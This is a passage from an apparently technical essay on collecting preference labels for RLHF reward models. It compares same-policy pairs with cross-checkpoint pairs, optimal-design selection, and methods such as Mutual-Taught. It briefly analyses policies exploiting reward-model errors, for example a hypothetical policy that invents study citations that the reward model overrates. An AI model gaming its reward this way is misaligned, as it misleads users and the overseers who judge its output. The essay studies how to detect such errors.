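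The dissimilar pairs often improved accuracy for the 350-million-parameter model, but made little difference for models of a billion parameters or more. This is less surprising given that similarity is probably a poor proxy for δ. Two summaries that differ only in who left whom have almost the same sentence embedding, though annotators can easily choose between them, while two accurate summaries in different words may have very different embeddings and be equally good. The measure also leaves out p(1 − p), so a good answer paired with nonsense counts as highly informative.

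Shen, Sharma and Qin also tested the effect of noise by flipping 30% of the labels at random and retraining the reward models, which kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs. Those percentages overstate how well the models withstood the noise, because guessing would be right half of the time. The models mostly still ranked responses in the right order, but their margins shrank as the noise increased, with predicted probabilities drifting toward 0.5.

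Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so it can stay high even when the labels lose much of their information. By the Fisher calculation, randomly flipping 30% of labels leaves 16% of the information in an evenly split pair and only about 5% in a pair with p = 0.92. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs may still get most signs right after that loss, but one trained on a few hundred expert labels could not.

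### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating responses is much cheaper than labelling them. A developer can sample many responses, estimate the information in every possible pair, and pay for labels only on the most informative ones. Statisticians call this optimal design, and most of its classical criteria reduce the information matrix to a single number in different ways.

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the total matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. Without the factor p(1 − p), the determinants in the two-feature example are 0.1 for two RL samples, 4.0 for two supervised samples and 6.65 for one of each. The cross-checkpoint pairs are therefore best by this criterion, even though their features are entangled.

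Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt, and selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling. The reward model was a small network that took embeddings of the prompt and response. They retrained it after every round, then measured how well it ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

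D-optimal selection did best and varied least between runs. Choosing the pairs closest to an even split did worse, as did choosing those with the largest predicted gap. This fits the formula, since the D-optimal rule favors pairs with both a large δ and a moderate p, while the other rules use only the predicted margin. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped, probably because pairs were then chosen using a more recent estimate of the weights. Comparing responses to different prompts improved efficiency further in most cases.

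The labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model, so the results don't show how well the rule works with labels from tired or inconsistent people. Liu and colleagues also point out that optimal-design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good these are when the reward model is a deep network. The features in the last layer change during training, so a pair that looked informative earlier may look ordinary later. Other researchers have extended the approach to choosing annotators as well as comparisons, which makes sense if some annotators know more about a subject than others.

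D-optimality treats all errors in the weights alike, but some hardly affect the final policy. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a criterion that takes this into account. Their results are for DPO, so they bear on reward models only by analogy. The loss in final policy quality, measured by reward minus the KL penalty, has upper and lower bounds that are both proportional to

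(1/n) · tr(I_π Σ_D⁻¹),

where n is the number of labels and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Σ_D is the average δδᵀ for the chosen pairs, up to a constant, when the model is linear. (The general version uses gradients in place of features.) I_π is the Fisher information of the best policy, which in the linear case is simply the covariance of the features in its responses. An error in a weight therefore costs more if the best policy's responses vary a lot in that feature.

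In the two-feature example, with the RL policy standing in for the best policy and constants left out, the criterion is 1.0 for pairs of RL samples, 0.21 for cross-checkpoint pairs and 0.18 for pairs of supervised samples. Lower is better, so supervised pairs rank ahead of cross-checkpoint pairs, the reverse of their order by determinant. This is because much of the information in cross-checkpoint pairs is about length, which barely varies among the RL policy's responses. Both criteria rank pairs of RL samples last by a wide margin, but that result depends on the linear model being right for both sets of responses. The theory of Han and colleagues makes a similar assumption.

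Their synthetic experiments are also evidence against ordinary sampling from one policy. In one set, the "policy" was a probability distribution over a list of items, heavily concentrated on some of them, and the true rewards were close together. One rule drew two different items according to the policy's probabilities, which is nearly what a developer does when sampling a same-policy pair from the supervised model. It performed poorly and hardly improved with more labels. Choosing pairs uniformly from the list worked better, and the optimal design worked best. The first rule probably did badly because a concentrated policy keeps producing the same few items, so the rewards of the others remain almost unknown. It also did badly in a second set of experiments with linear features.

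Real responses are seldom exact repeats. The tests with language models showed that the design improves on arbitrary pairs, but they did not show that it improves on a rival theory of sampling. Han and colleagues used GPT-2-large to generate eight responses to each of 175 prompts from a film-review dataset, and labelled one pair per prompt. Choosing that pair by their design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than choosing it arbitrarily. In a larger test, they used the design to select half or more of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting policy's responses more often than those of a policy trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size.

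A developer who wants every response to come from one checkpoint can still use this result by drawing eight samples and labelling the most informative pair. This raises the average δδᵀ, although the selected responses are no longer two independent draws. Drawing more samples can't add variation that the checkpoint lacks. For example, if the RL policy always writes to the length limit, more samples won't show what annotators think of short summaries.

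### Large gaps and near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to the classical criteria altogether. Their goal is to identify the preferred response in every pair in a given collection. Suppose the current data put one pair's margin between 1 and 3 and another's between −0.2 and 0.4. A method that reduces uncertainty would label the first pair because its interval is wider, even though its preferred response is already clear. The second interval includes zero, so either response could be the preferred one. Zhao and Jun divide the uncertainty in each margin by the size of the margin, and choose which pairs to label so as to minimize the largest of these ratios.

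Under this objective, the near-ties determine how many labels are needed. Halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to establish its sign. Some of those labels can go to other pairs, since these can help to estimate the same weights. Zhao and Jun report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic data.

This may not be the right objective for RLHF. If the reward model reverses two responses whose true scores differ by 0.05, a policy that picks the wrong one loses 0.05. If the scores differ by 3, the policy loses 3, yet each mistake counts as one misclassified pair. Zhao and Jun argue, in reply to an older criterion, that a reward model has to do more than find the best response, because alignment also depends on the order of the rest. That is true, but it doesn't mean that every pair matters equally.

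The most direct evidence on gaps comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They generated responses to the UltraFeedback prompts with 30 open models from 12 families, used various rules to choose one pair per prompt, and trained a separate Bradley–Terry reward model on each resulting dataset. For most rules, a language model labelled the pairs by scoring each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The middle column below shows each reward model's improvement on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, over the untrained starting model's score of 0.290. The DPO column shows the average improvement of a policy trained directly on the same pairs.

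| Rule for choosing the pair | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Best and worst of all 30, by the judge's scores | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| Likely best against likely worst, with some randomness (DRTS) | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two responses at random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Two likely winners (Double Thompson Sampling) | +0.224 | +0.023 |
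| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B, with no judge | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, selecting for a large gap beat random selection, while choosing two strong responses was clearly worse than random. Choosing the most uncertain outcome was no better than random.

This is consistent with the Fisher formula. Information rises with the gap until about 92% of annotators agree, and the gap between two random responses from a pool of ordinary chat models may well be smaller than that. The labels also came from a judge that scored each response separately, so small differences in its scores could easily be errors. Human annotators disagree in other ways, so the best gap might be different for them.

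The advantage was also smaller for reward models than for DPO. Policies trained by DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs, but a reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the score of one trained on the full original dataset. For two other sets of prompts, the existing curated pairs produced better reward models than any of the new selections.

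The last row of the table matters most for the choice between one policy and two. It pairs a large Qwen model with a tiny one, which guarantees a big difference in quality and is the recipe behind part of Olmo 3's data. This pairing gave the best DPO result and by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity, since the same two models supply every pair. The shift between the two models probably dominates the average δδᵀ, so a reward model can learn little else from the labels. Some of the labels must also be wrong, since no judge checks them, and the experiment can't separate the effect of wrong labels from that of low diversity.

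Pairing an RL policy with the supervised model it was trained from also fixes the two sources, but the labels are still checked, because an annotator reads both responses and can prefer the older model's. The two checkpoints are also likely to be much more similar than a 32-billion-parameter model and one about fifty times smaller. The narrowness should therefore be milder, but it would grow as training moved the policy further from the supervised model and made its responses more uniform.

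## The case for pairs from the current policy

Pairs of RL samples ranked last in the two-feature example, but that example assumed that one set of weights describes what annotators want from both models' responses. The usual argument for drawing both responses from the current policy treats that assumption as false. It has three premises: reinforcement learning uses the reward model only to compare responses that the current policy would write, reward models are less accurate on responses unlike their training data, and new labels on the current policy's responses restore that accuracy. The first premise can be shown algebraically, but the other two need experimental evidence.

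### What each update needs from the reward model

Take one prompt, and let R(A) be the penalized reward of response A. Reinforcement learning tries to raise J, the average of R over the policy's own responses. The standard formula for the gradient of J is

∇J = E[R(A) ∇log π(A)],

where E is an average over responses sampled from the current policy, and ∇log π(A) is the change in the policy's parameters that raises the log-probability of A fastest.

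The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1, so raising some means lowering others, and E[∇log π(A)] is zero. Now draw a second response B independently from the same policy. Because B is independent of A, E[R(B) ∇log π(A)] equals E[R(B)] times zero. Subtracting it changes nothing:

∇J = E[(R(A) − R(B)) ∇log π(A)].

The same holds with A and B exchanged. Averaging the two versions gives

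∇J = ½ E[(R(A) − R(B)) (∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B))].

Part of R(A) − R(B) comes from the KL penalty, which the developer can compute exactly from the two models' probabilities. The reward model supplies only r(A) − r(B), the margin between two responses from the same policy. Without the penalty, r replaces R in the formula.

Suppose that a policy can write only two responses to a prompt, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and that a single parameter, the log-odds, controls p. The formula then reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference between the responses' scores. If the scores differ by one point, the gradient is 0.25 when the policy writes each response half of the time and about 0.01 when it writes one of them 99% of the time.

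Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares responses explicitly by sampling several for each prompt and scoring each one relative to the rest. PPO instead compares each response with an estimate of the policy's average score.

The formula also describes how the reward model's errors affect training. Let e(A) be the learned score of A minus its true score. The error in the gradient is the same expression with e in place of R, so any error shared by all of the policy's responses to a prompt cancels. Suppose a reward model overrates every long response by two points. While the policy writes both long and short responses, this error pushes it toward long ones. Once it writes only long responses, the error cancels, but the remaining score differences don't push the policy back toward short ones.

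This algebra does not by itself show that annotators should label same-policy pairs. It identifies the differences that an update uses, but a developer can estimate those differences indirectly. If C is a response from the supervised model, then

r(A) − r(B) = [r(A) − r(C)] − [r(B) − r(C)],

so two cross-checkpoint comparisons also determine the margin between A and B. For one pair considered alone, the indirect route is wasteful. If every label were equally informative, it would take four times as many labels to reach the same precision. But a reward model shares its parameters across all pairs, and cross-checkpoint labels can be more informative one by one. With enough labels and a reward model able to represent people's preferences exactly, either kind of pair would do. The argument therefore depends on how reward models fail.

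The formula also covers only a single update. Each update changes the policy, so labels on samples drawn before it are slightly out of date afterward.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

Ackermann and colleagues extend their argument about distribution shift to the gradient. A reward model of limited size fits the supervised model's responses at the expense of later ones, so the estimated gradient is generally wrong from the second update onward. They prove that this error exists but not how large it is. A large reward model might match people's preferences closely enough that the error is unimportant.

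The obvious test is to measure a reward model's accuracy on responses from successive policies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports such figures from an Anthropic project in which crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies. Accuracy was 74% on the base set, which came from the initial models, 70% on the set from best-of-N sampling, and 67% on the "online" set, which came from models already trained with RLHF.

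The argument predicts this decline, but the decline has another possible cause. Better models write fewer bad replies, so pairs of their replies may be harder for both annotators and the reward model to rank.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different question but provides a useful check. It uses rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model applies to grade responses. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics from the prompts alone, so there was no distribution of training responses for later responses to drift away from. Yet the rubrics' accuracy fell from 66.2% on pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base to 40.3% on pairs from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. (Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties counted as errors.) Stronger responses can evidently be harder to rank even without distribution shift, so Anthropic's falling accuracies are only weak evidence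 of such a shift.

A reward model's errors on good responses do serious harm. Zhang and colleagues show why with a simplified model in which true quality and learned scores are both uniform between 0 and 1 under the starting policy. The best policy under the KL penalty then gives a response with score u a weight proportional to e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, it draws 63% of its responses from the tenth that the reward model scores highest, even though it is only 1.3 nats from the starting policy. If the reward model ranks that tenth badly, most of the final policy's output suffers, even if it ranks the other responses well.

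Their model assumes that the learned score depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. A reward model biased toward longer responses breaks this assumption. The calculation is still a good reason to label excellent responses, which the starting policy rarely writes. A developer can wait until training makes such responses common and then label samples from the improved policy, or label responses from a stronger model now.

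### Collecting labels while the policy trains

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was the earliest direct test of collecting new labels during language model training. The researchers started from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and labelers picked the best response from each set of four. In the offline condition, all responses came from the initial model. In the online condition, the researchers kept collecting labels during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model 19 times on everything collected so far. They collected three quarters of the labels gathered during training in its first half.

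With 60,000 labels per condition, the online policy wrote better summaries of Reddit posts than the offline policy. Ziegler and colleagues give its win rate as 71% in their introduction and 64% in their results table. On news articles, its win rate was 65%. They also found that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

The comparison used 1,024 posts, with a majority vote of three labelers on each, so the sampling error on these win rates is only about 1.5 percentage points. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. On the Reddit task, an online policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels probably didn't make the policy worse, so chance differences between runs can probably move a win rate ten points from an even split. The online advantage is larger than that and appeared on both datasets, but each result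 comes from one run per condition.

The style tasks showed no such benefit. Labelers rewarded either cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations of a passage of fiction, with 5,000 labels per condition. The online policy won 50% of comparisons on cheerfulness and 52% on description, even though the policies had moved far from the initial model, with KL divergences of about 10 and 6 nats. Apparently the reward model could recognise cheerful prose in responses quite unlike its training data. KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to when labels go out of date, because that also depends on how hard the preferred quality is to recognise.

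The online condition was not a pure test of same-policy pairs either. To track progress, the researchers regularly showed labelers two responses from the initial model beside two from the current policy, and they added those labels to the training data. The better reward model had therefore learned from both same-policy and cross-policy comparisons.

Online collection also caused practical problems. Data gathering, reward modelling and reinforcement learning ran together, so a bug in any of them stopped the whole system. Labelers' mistakes often entered the training data before anyone noticed them. In the summarisation runs, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy, and say that the online setup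 made this harder to catch. Since the same pool of labelers judged the final policies, the online policy's advantage may partly reflect better adaptation to their habits.

They recommended collecting labels in batches instead. The developer trains a reward model, freezes it, finishes a round of reinforcement learning, and then samples the next batch from the new policy. Some of the same researchers took this approach in the later summarisation project.

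Anthropic worked at a similar pace, deploying new RLHF models to its crowdworkers roughly every week and adding the new comparisons to the old. This made the dataset larger as well as more current, so any improvement might have come from having more labels. To control for size, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model only on base data and another on the same total number of comparisons, drawn from a mixture of base, best-of-N and online data. The mixture led to a better assistant.

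That result is good evidence that the source of the responses matters, separately from the number of labels. But it only supports using a mixture that includes recent samples, not using recent samples alone. The mixture also covered a wider range of quality than the base data, which may have helped regardless of how close the responses were to the current policy.

### Pairs from the policy or from a stronger model

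Zhang and colleagues tested borrowing responses from another model. For each of 5,000 medical prompts, they sampled two responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy they were about to train, and two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each set of pairs and on both together, then used each reward model to train the policy with GRPO.

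The win rates below are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. HealthBench is a medical benchmark that grades responses against criteria written by experts.

| Training pairs for the reward model | Pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the starting policy | 5,000 | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Two samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,000 | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both sets | 10,000 | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

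Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 10.8% of comparisons and scored 0.1721 on HealthBench, so all three reward models helped. Pairs from the starting policy worked better than pairs from Gemini on both measures. With 1,000 test prompts, the gap in win rate is a little over two standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

The combined set had the highest win rate, but it was also twice as large, and its HealthBench score was no better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Gemini pairs trained the reward model to favor superficial features that a language-model judge scores highly. That is plausible, since GPT-4.1 both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. A third condition with 10,000 pairs from the starting policy would have shown whether the combined set won more often simply because it was larger.

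In every condition, both responses in a pair came from the same model. The experiment therefore tests closeness to the policy and provides no evidence on whether the two responses should share a source. Its "on-policy" pairs also came from the policy before reinforcement learning, and nobody relabelled samples during training. Distance from the policy may not fully explain the poor result with Gemini. Two answers from a very strong model are often both good, so GPT-4.1's choice between them may have been close to arbitrary.

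The disadvantage of distant pairs may also shrink with more data. Zhang and colleagues point out that other teams have trained good reward models on responses from unrelated models, using up to 20 million examples. But they note that this much data is hard to find in specialised fields such as medicine.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to language models that reason before they judge. Its two-stage method, from Meta, first trains a language model as a judge, using reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. The judge then compares several of the policy's responses at a time, and its verdicts serve as the reward for training the policy. In the paper's tests, judges trained on-policy outperformed both judges trained off-policy and models only prompted to judge, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

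This supports training a judge on the kind of responses it will later grade, and it shows that the benefit extends beyond reward models that output a single number. However, the judge was trained with verifiable rewards, not human preferences. A program can check answers quickly and gives the same result every time, so a developer can refresh this training data whenever the policy changes. Human labels on two similar essays are slower to collect and much noisier.

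### When the policy's samples grow alike

Reinforcement learning usually makes a policy's responses less varied, so pairs from the same policy become harder to rank just when the developer most needs labels on them. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared four responses at a time and agreed with one another on the best one only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They attributed part of the disagreement to pairs of similar outputs, which are common when all the responses come from one policy. Agreement was also low on RL samples in the later summarisation project.

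The hardest pairs to label are often nearly identical, and a wrong margin between two such samples barely affects the policy-gradient update because ∇log π(A) and ∇log π(B) are nearly equal. Common implementations of GRPO weaken this partial protection by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation. A group of almost equally good responses then gets scores as widely spread as any other group's, so small errors in the reward model produce full-sized updates.

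The argument for same-policy pairs also doesn't cover behaviour that the policy has stopped producing. If every response now opens with a compliment, comparing two of them can't show whether people like the compliments. The developer still needs to know this, even though the current gradient doesn't depend on it.

Policies lose variety at different rates. Ackermann and colleagues drew 20 samples per prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot after PPO training, grouped those that meant the same thing, and found an average of 11.9 groups. Their own method, which trains against a series of reward models, produced only slightly fewer, at 11.3. They give no figure for the supervised model, so the total loss of variety is unknown, but a policy that gives about a dozen different answers to a prompt still leaves annotators plenty to compare. The responses were short, and a larger model trained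 for longer might behave differently.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic expected a single RLHF policy to produce too little variety, so they collected data from several models at once, using snapshots from different points in RL training and different rounds of data collection. This also let them compare the models. Two replies from different snapshots form a cross-checkpoint pair or a closely related cross-model pair, so the best-known example of online collection deliberately departed from strict same-policy sampling. Raising the sampling temperature can also add variety, and it keeps both responses within one policy if both are sampled at the same temperature.

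### Substitutes for new labels

Because new labels are expensive, two groups have tried to adapt the reward model to the current policy without them.

Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old pairs. If π₁ is the supervised model and πᵢ the current policy, the weight on a pair is

w = [πᵢ(A) πᵢ(B)] / [π₁(A) π₁(B)].

A pair whose two responses have each become ten times as probable counts 100 times as much. In principle, minimising the weighted loss on old pairs is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss on new same-policy pairs. But the weights quickly become too large to use. For two typical summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised policy, w would be about 3 × 10^16. The supervised model would also almost never have written such a pair, and reweighting cannot recover information about responses that are missing from the data.

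The method nevertheless produced large gains over PPO in summarisation, again judged by a gold model. For a one-billion-parameter model trained with three random seeds, the average win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. Single runs with other models improved by 9 to 28 points. On chatbot prompts, the gains were only about three points. Retraining the reward model takes little extra time; in one setup, it lengthened the whole process from 549 to 653 minutes.

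The weights probably weren't responsible for the gain, because Ackermann and colleagues damped them so heavily. They capped the ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no pair could count more than 0.23% above normal, and a pair that had become a billion times less probable kept 98% of its weight. Without the cap, powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The KL penalty's newer reference point probably explains much of the gain. Retraining may also contribute by giving the new reward model slightly different errors, so that the policy can't keep exploiting the old ones, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

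Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, use new responses but no new human labels. They note that PPO more than doubled the average length of responses in their setting, which suggests that the reward model was scoring text unlike its training data. One version of their method samples pairs of responses from the trained policy and encourages the reward model to represent both in terms of what they have in common. The other generates artificial preferences by sampling ten responses to a prompt and grouping those with the same meaning. If at least half fall into one group, it takes the chosen response from that group and the rejected one from outside it. This assumes that the answer a model gives most often is probably its best.

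They then retrained the reward model on the old human preferences plus the artificial ones, and trained a new policy from the supervised model. On AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 instructions, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%, as judged by simulated annotators. In a separate experiment with human annotators, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. The human result could be due to chance in a test of that size, though the simulated results also improved on two other benchmarks.

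The artificial labels agreed with the simulated annotators only 59% of the time. If the errors were random, the labels would retain about 3% of the information in an evenly split pair. The errors were probably not random, since the chosen responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. Lang and colleagues also tried labelling the policy's pairs with the old reward model. This reached 48.9%, even though the labels added no outside information about what people prefer. Having the policy judge its own pairs reached 46.0%, slightly below ordinary PPO.

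When Ackermann and colleagues implemented the artificial-preference method, it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. On the summarisation task, it averaged 57.1% over three seeds, against 62.9% for PPO, and varied much more between runs. They worked from the published description, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gap. Unlabelled samples show which responses the policy now writes, but they don't rank them. Mutual-Taught, a 2025 method, gets a ranking by assuming that a newer checkpoint's response is better than an older one's, so each of its training pairs comes from two checkpoints.

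## The case for comparing the RL policy with its supervised ancestor

To find out whether training improved a model, a developer can ask people whether they prefer its old or new answers. Mutual-Taught automates this comparison. Each update in reinforcement learning needs only the margins between the current policy's own responses, but at the end of a run the developer also wants to know whether the policy writes better responses than the supervised model it started from. Same-policy pairs can't show this, however many of them annotators label, so a reward model trained only on such pairs has to extrapolate to compare the two models.

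### Measuring the whole run

For a given prompt, let a be a response from the RL policy, b a response from its supervised ancestor, and r* the true score. The improvement in average quality is

E[r*(a)] − E[r*(b)] = E[r*(a) − r*(b)].

The right-hand side is the average true margin of a cross-checkpoint pair, so labels on such pairs are direct evidence about the improvement. Two samples from the same policy have an average margin of zero, however good or bad the policy is.

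If e is the learned score minus the true score, a developer who uses the learned scores misjudges the improvement by E[e(a)] − E[e(b)]. An error shared by all of the policy's responses cancels out of the policy gradient but not out of this difference. For example, a reward model that overrates every RL response by one point but scores the supervised model's responses correctly overstates the improvement by one point, and labels on pairs of RL samples would not reveal the mistake.

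Annotators choose between responses without scoring them, so the policy's win rate against its ancestor doesn't directly measure how much it improved. Suppose the RL response is better by 0.5 points on nine prompts in ten and worse by 8 points on the tenth, perhaps because it gives dangerous medical advice. The average margin is −0.35, yet annotators would prefer the RL policy's response 56% of the time. Fitting a reward model to the labels can recover the size of the rare failure if the model can distinguish the prompts that cause it.

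### Responses that no comparison links

Suppose annotators only compare responses from the same checkpoint. Given two RL responses to a prompt, they prefer the first 73% of the time, and they do the same with two supervised responses. Scores of 1 and 0 within each pair fit these labels. If the supervised responses keep those scores, RL scores of 11 and 10, or −9 and −10, fit equally well. The labels are therefore as consistent with RL making the responses much worse as with RL making them much better.

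We can draw the comparisons for a prompt as a graph, with a line between every two responses that annotators have compared. If the lines join all the responses into one group, the labels determine their scores up to a shared constant. If the responses fall into separate groups, each group has its own constant, and the labels don't determine the differences between these constants.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt is harmless, but an offset between two groups of those responses changes the policy. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, an offset of half a point multiplies the odds of the favored group relative to the other by e^10, or about 22,000, in the optimal policy.

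Neural reward models don't store a separate score for each response, so they assign the two groups some relative level anyway. In the simplified model r = η·φ, we estimate the weights η from same-policy pairs from both checkpoints, and the relative level is η·(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average features of the two checkpoints' responses. This can work well. If accuracy varies among each checkpoint's responses, annotators' choices reveal how much they value it, and the reward model can give the RL policy's responses higher scores for being more accurate on average.

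The inference fails for a feature that is constant within each checkpoint's responses but differs between the two checkpoints, because its weight affects none of the labelled margins. It can also fail when a feature's value depends on its amount. For instance, annotators might like a second example in an explanation but dislike a tenth. If the supervised model writes one or two examples and the RL policy writes nine or ten, a reward model would have to interpolate the value of every number in between.

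The link between checkpoints can be indirect, as it was for Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised policies. When annotators compare responses from both checkpoints with human-written references, the comparisons connect all the responses in one group, but the estimated offset between the checkpoints then contains the noise from two sets of comparisons.

Estimating one average offset doesn't take many labels. When annotators are close to evenly split, each cross-checkpoint label carries about 0.25 units of Fisher information about the offset, so 400 labels give a standard error of 0.1 points. Those 400 labels are a small addition to a dataset of tens of thousands of comparisons. But the offset may differ between prompts. If a policy has become better at recipes and worse at legal questions, its average offset could be zero, and the developer would need enough labels on each subject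 to notice the changes.

### A flaw that every response shares

The most useful cross-checkpoint labels are probably those that expose something the policy now does every time. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that cite a scientific study. The supervised model cites one in 5% of its answers, but by the end of reinforcement learning the policy does so in every answer and usually invents the study. The reward model adds one point for a citation, while careful annotators would take one off. The policy's answers are also half a point better in other respects, and the reward model scores that improvement correctly.

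Two RL samples both contain citations, so the reward model's error in scoring citations cancels, and labels on these pairs can't correct it. Only one answer has a citation in 9.5% of pairs of supervised samples, compared with 95% of cross-checkpoint pairs. The reward model predicts that the RL policy will win 81% of cross-checkpoint comparisons, but annotators would choose the policy's answers only 39% of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error of the win rate is about five percentage points, so the developer would almost certainly notice the 42-point gap.

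Labels on supervised samples might eventually correct the error too, but this depends on how often the supervised model shows the flaw. If it cited a study in only one answer per thousand, about 20 of 10,000 supervised pairs would have one answer that cites a study and one that doesn't.

The example assumes that annotators check the citations. If they are impressed by the citations without checking them, their labels will confirm the reward model's error. Even accurate labels don't show which feature caused the preference, because the policy's tone and layout probably changed along with its use of citations. The two-feature calculation had the same problem, and pairs that vary in only one of these features at a time help to resolve it.

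### Mutual-Taught

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a training method around cross-checkpoint pairs without collecting new labels. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and FsfairX-Llama3-RM-v0.1, also an eight-billion-parameter model, as the reward model. They split the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, two for updating the policy and one for updating the reward model.

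The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. To discourage long answers, the method chooses the shortest response with an above-average score and rejects the lowest-scoring response. It trains the policy on these pairs with DPO and saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. On 2,000 prompts, the reward model then compares each checkpoint with the policy from before the update, and the checkpoint with the highest win rate becomes the new policy. If no checkpoint wins at least 60% of the time, training stops.

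Next, the old and new policies each write one response to every prompt reserved for the reward model. The method labels the new policy's response as preferred, on the assumption that the update improved the policy. A filter discards a pair if the old reward model scores the newer response at least one standard deviation below the older one, using the standard deviation of that model's scores for the older policy's responses. Pairs in which the newer response scores only slightly lower stay in the training data.

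Shi and colleagues tested the updated reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| After one update | 98.3 | 63.9 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 85.8 |
| After two updates | 98.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 95.7 | 87.0 |

The final average slightly exceeds the 86.7 that Shi and colleagues report for GPT-4o, but the entire gain comes from reasoning. Accuracy in the other three categories fell after the first update, and after the second their combined change from the start was zero. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy was already strong at reasoning, which made its pairs in that area better training data, but they did not test this explanation separately.

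The policy also improved. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, rose from 20.6% to 38.4%. Repeated DPO with an unchanged reward model reached 47.2% and 34.7%, even though it used all three parts of the data to train the policy. GPT-4 judged the responses on both benchmarks, so these win rates do not come from human raters.

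The updated reward models also improved a policy whose responses were not used to train them. Shi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO, using each reward model in turn to rank Mistral's responses. Mistral's length-adjusted win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. This makes it less likely that the reward model had only learned patterns specific to one Llama policy's responses.

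An ablation compared updating the reward model on same-policy pairs, cross-checkpoint pairs, and a mixture of both. The same-policy pairs came from the first round of policy training, and the original reward model labelled them. The mixture, which the main experiments used, gave the best policy. Using only same-policy pairs lowered the policy's results by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. Using only cross-checkpoint pairs lowered the results less but slightly reduced the reward model's accuracy. Shi and colleagues think the same-policy pairs kept the reward model from losing what it had already learned.

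This is weaker evidence against same-policy pairs than it looks. The labels on those pairs came from the same reward model that then trained on them, so they added no new information about preferences. Subtracting the losses from the final results leaves about 47.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.9% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as repeated DPO with a reward model that was never updated. The responses also came from the policy before its first update. Fresh human labels on pairs from the updated policy could have produced a very different result. The mixture may also have had the advantage of more pairs.

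### The circularity of assumed labels

The old reward model determined how the policy changed, and the new reward model learns to give those changes higher scores. The Bradley–Terry model shows how circular this can become.

Let π_old and π_new be the policies before and after an update. Given two responses A and B, one from each policy, the probability that A came from the new one is

σ(log[π_new(A)/π_old(A)] − log[π_new(B)/π_old(B)]).

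If the newer response always gets the preferred label, a sufficiently flexible reward model minimises its loss by matching this probability. Up to a constant, its score for a response y is then

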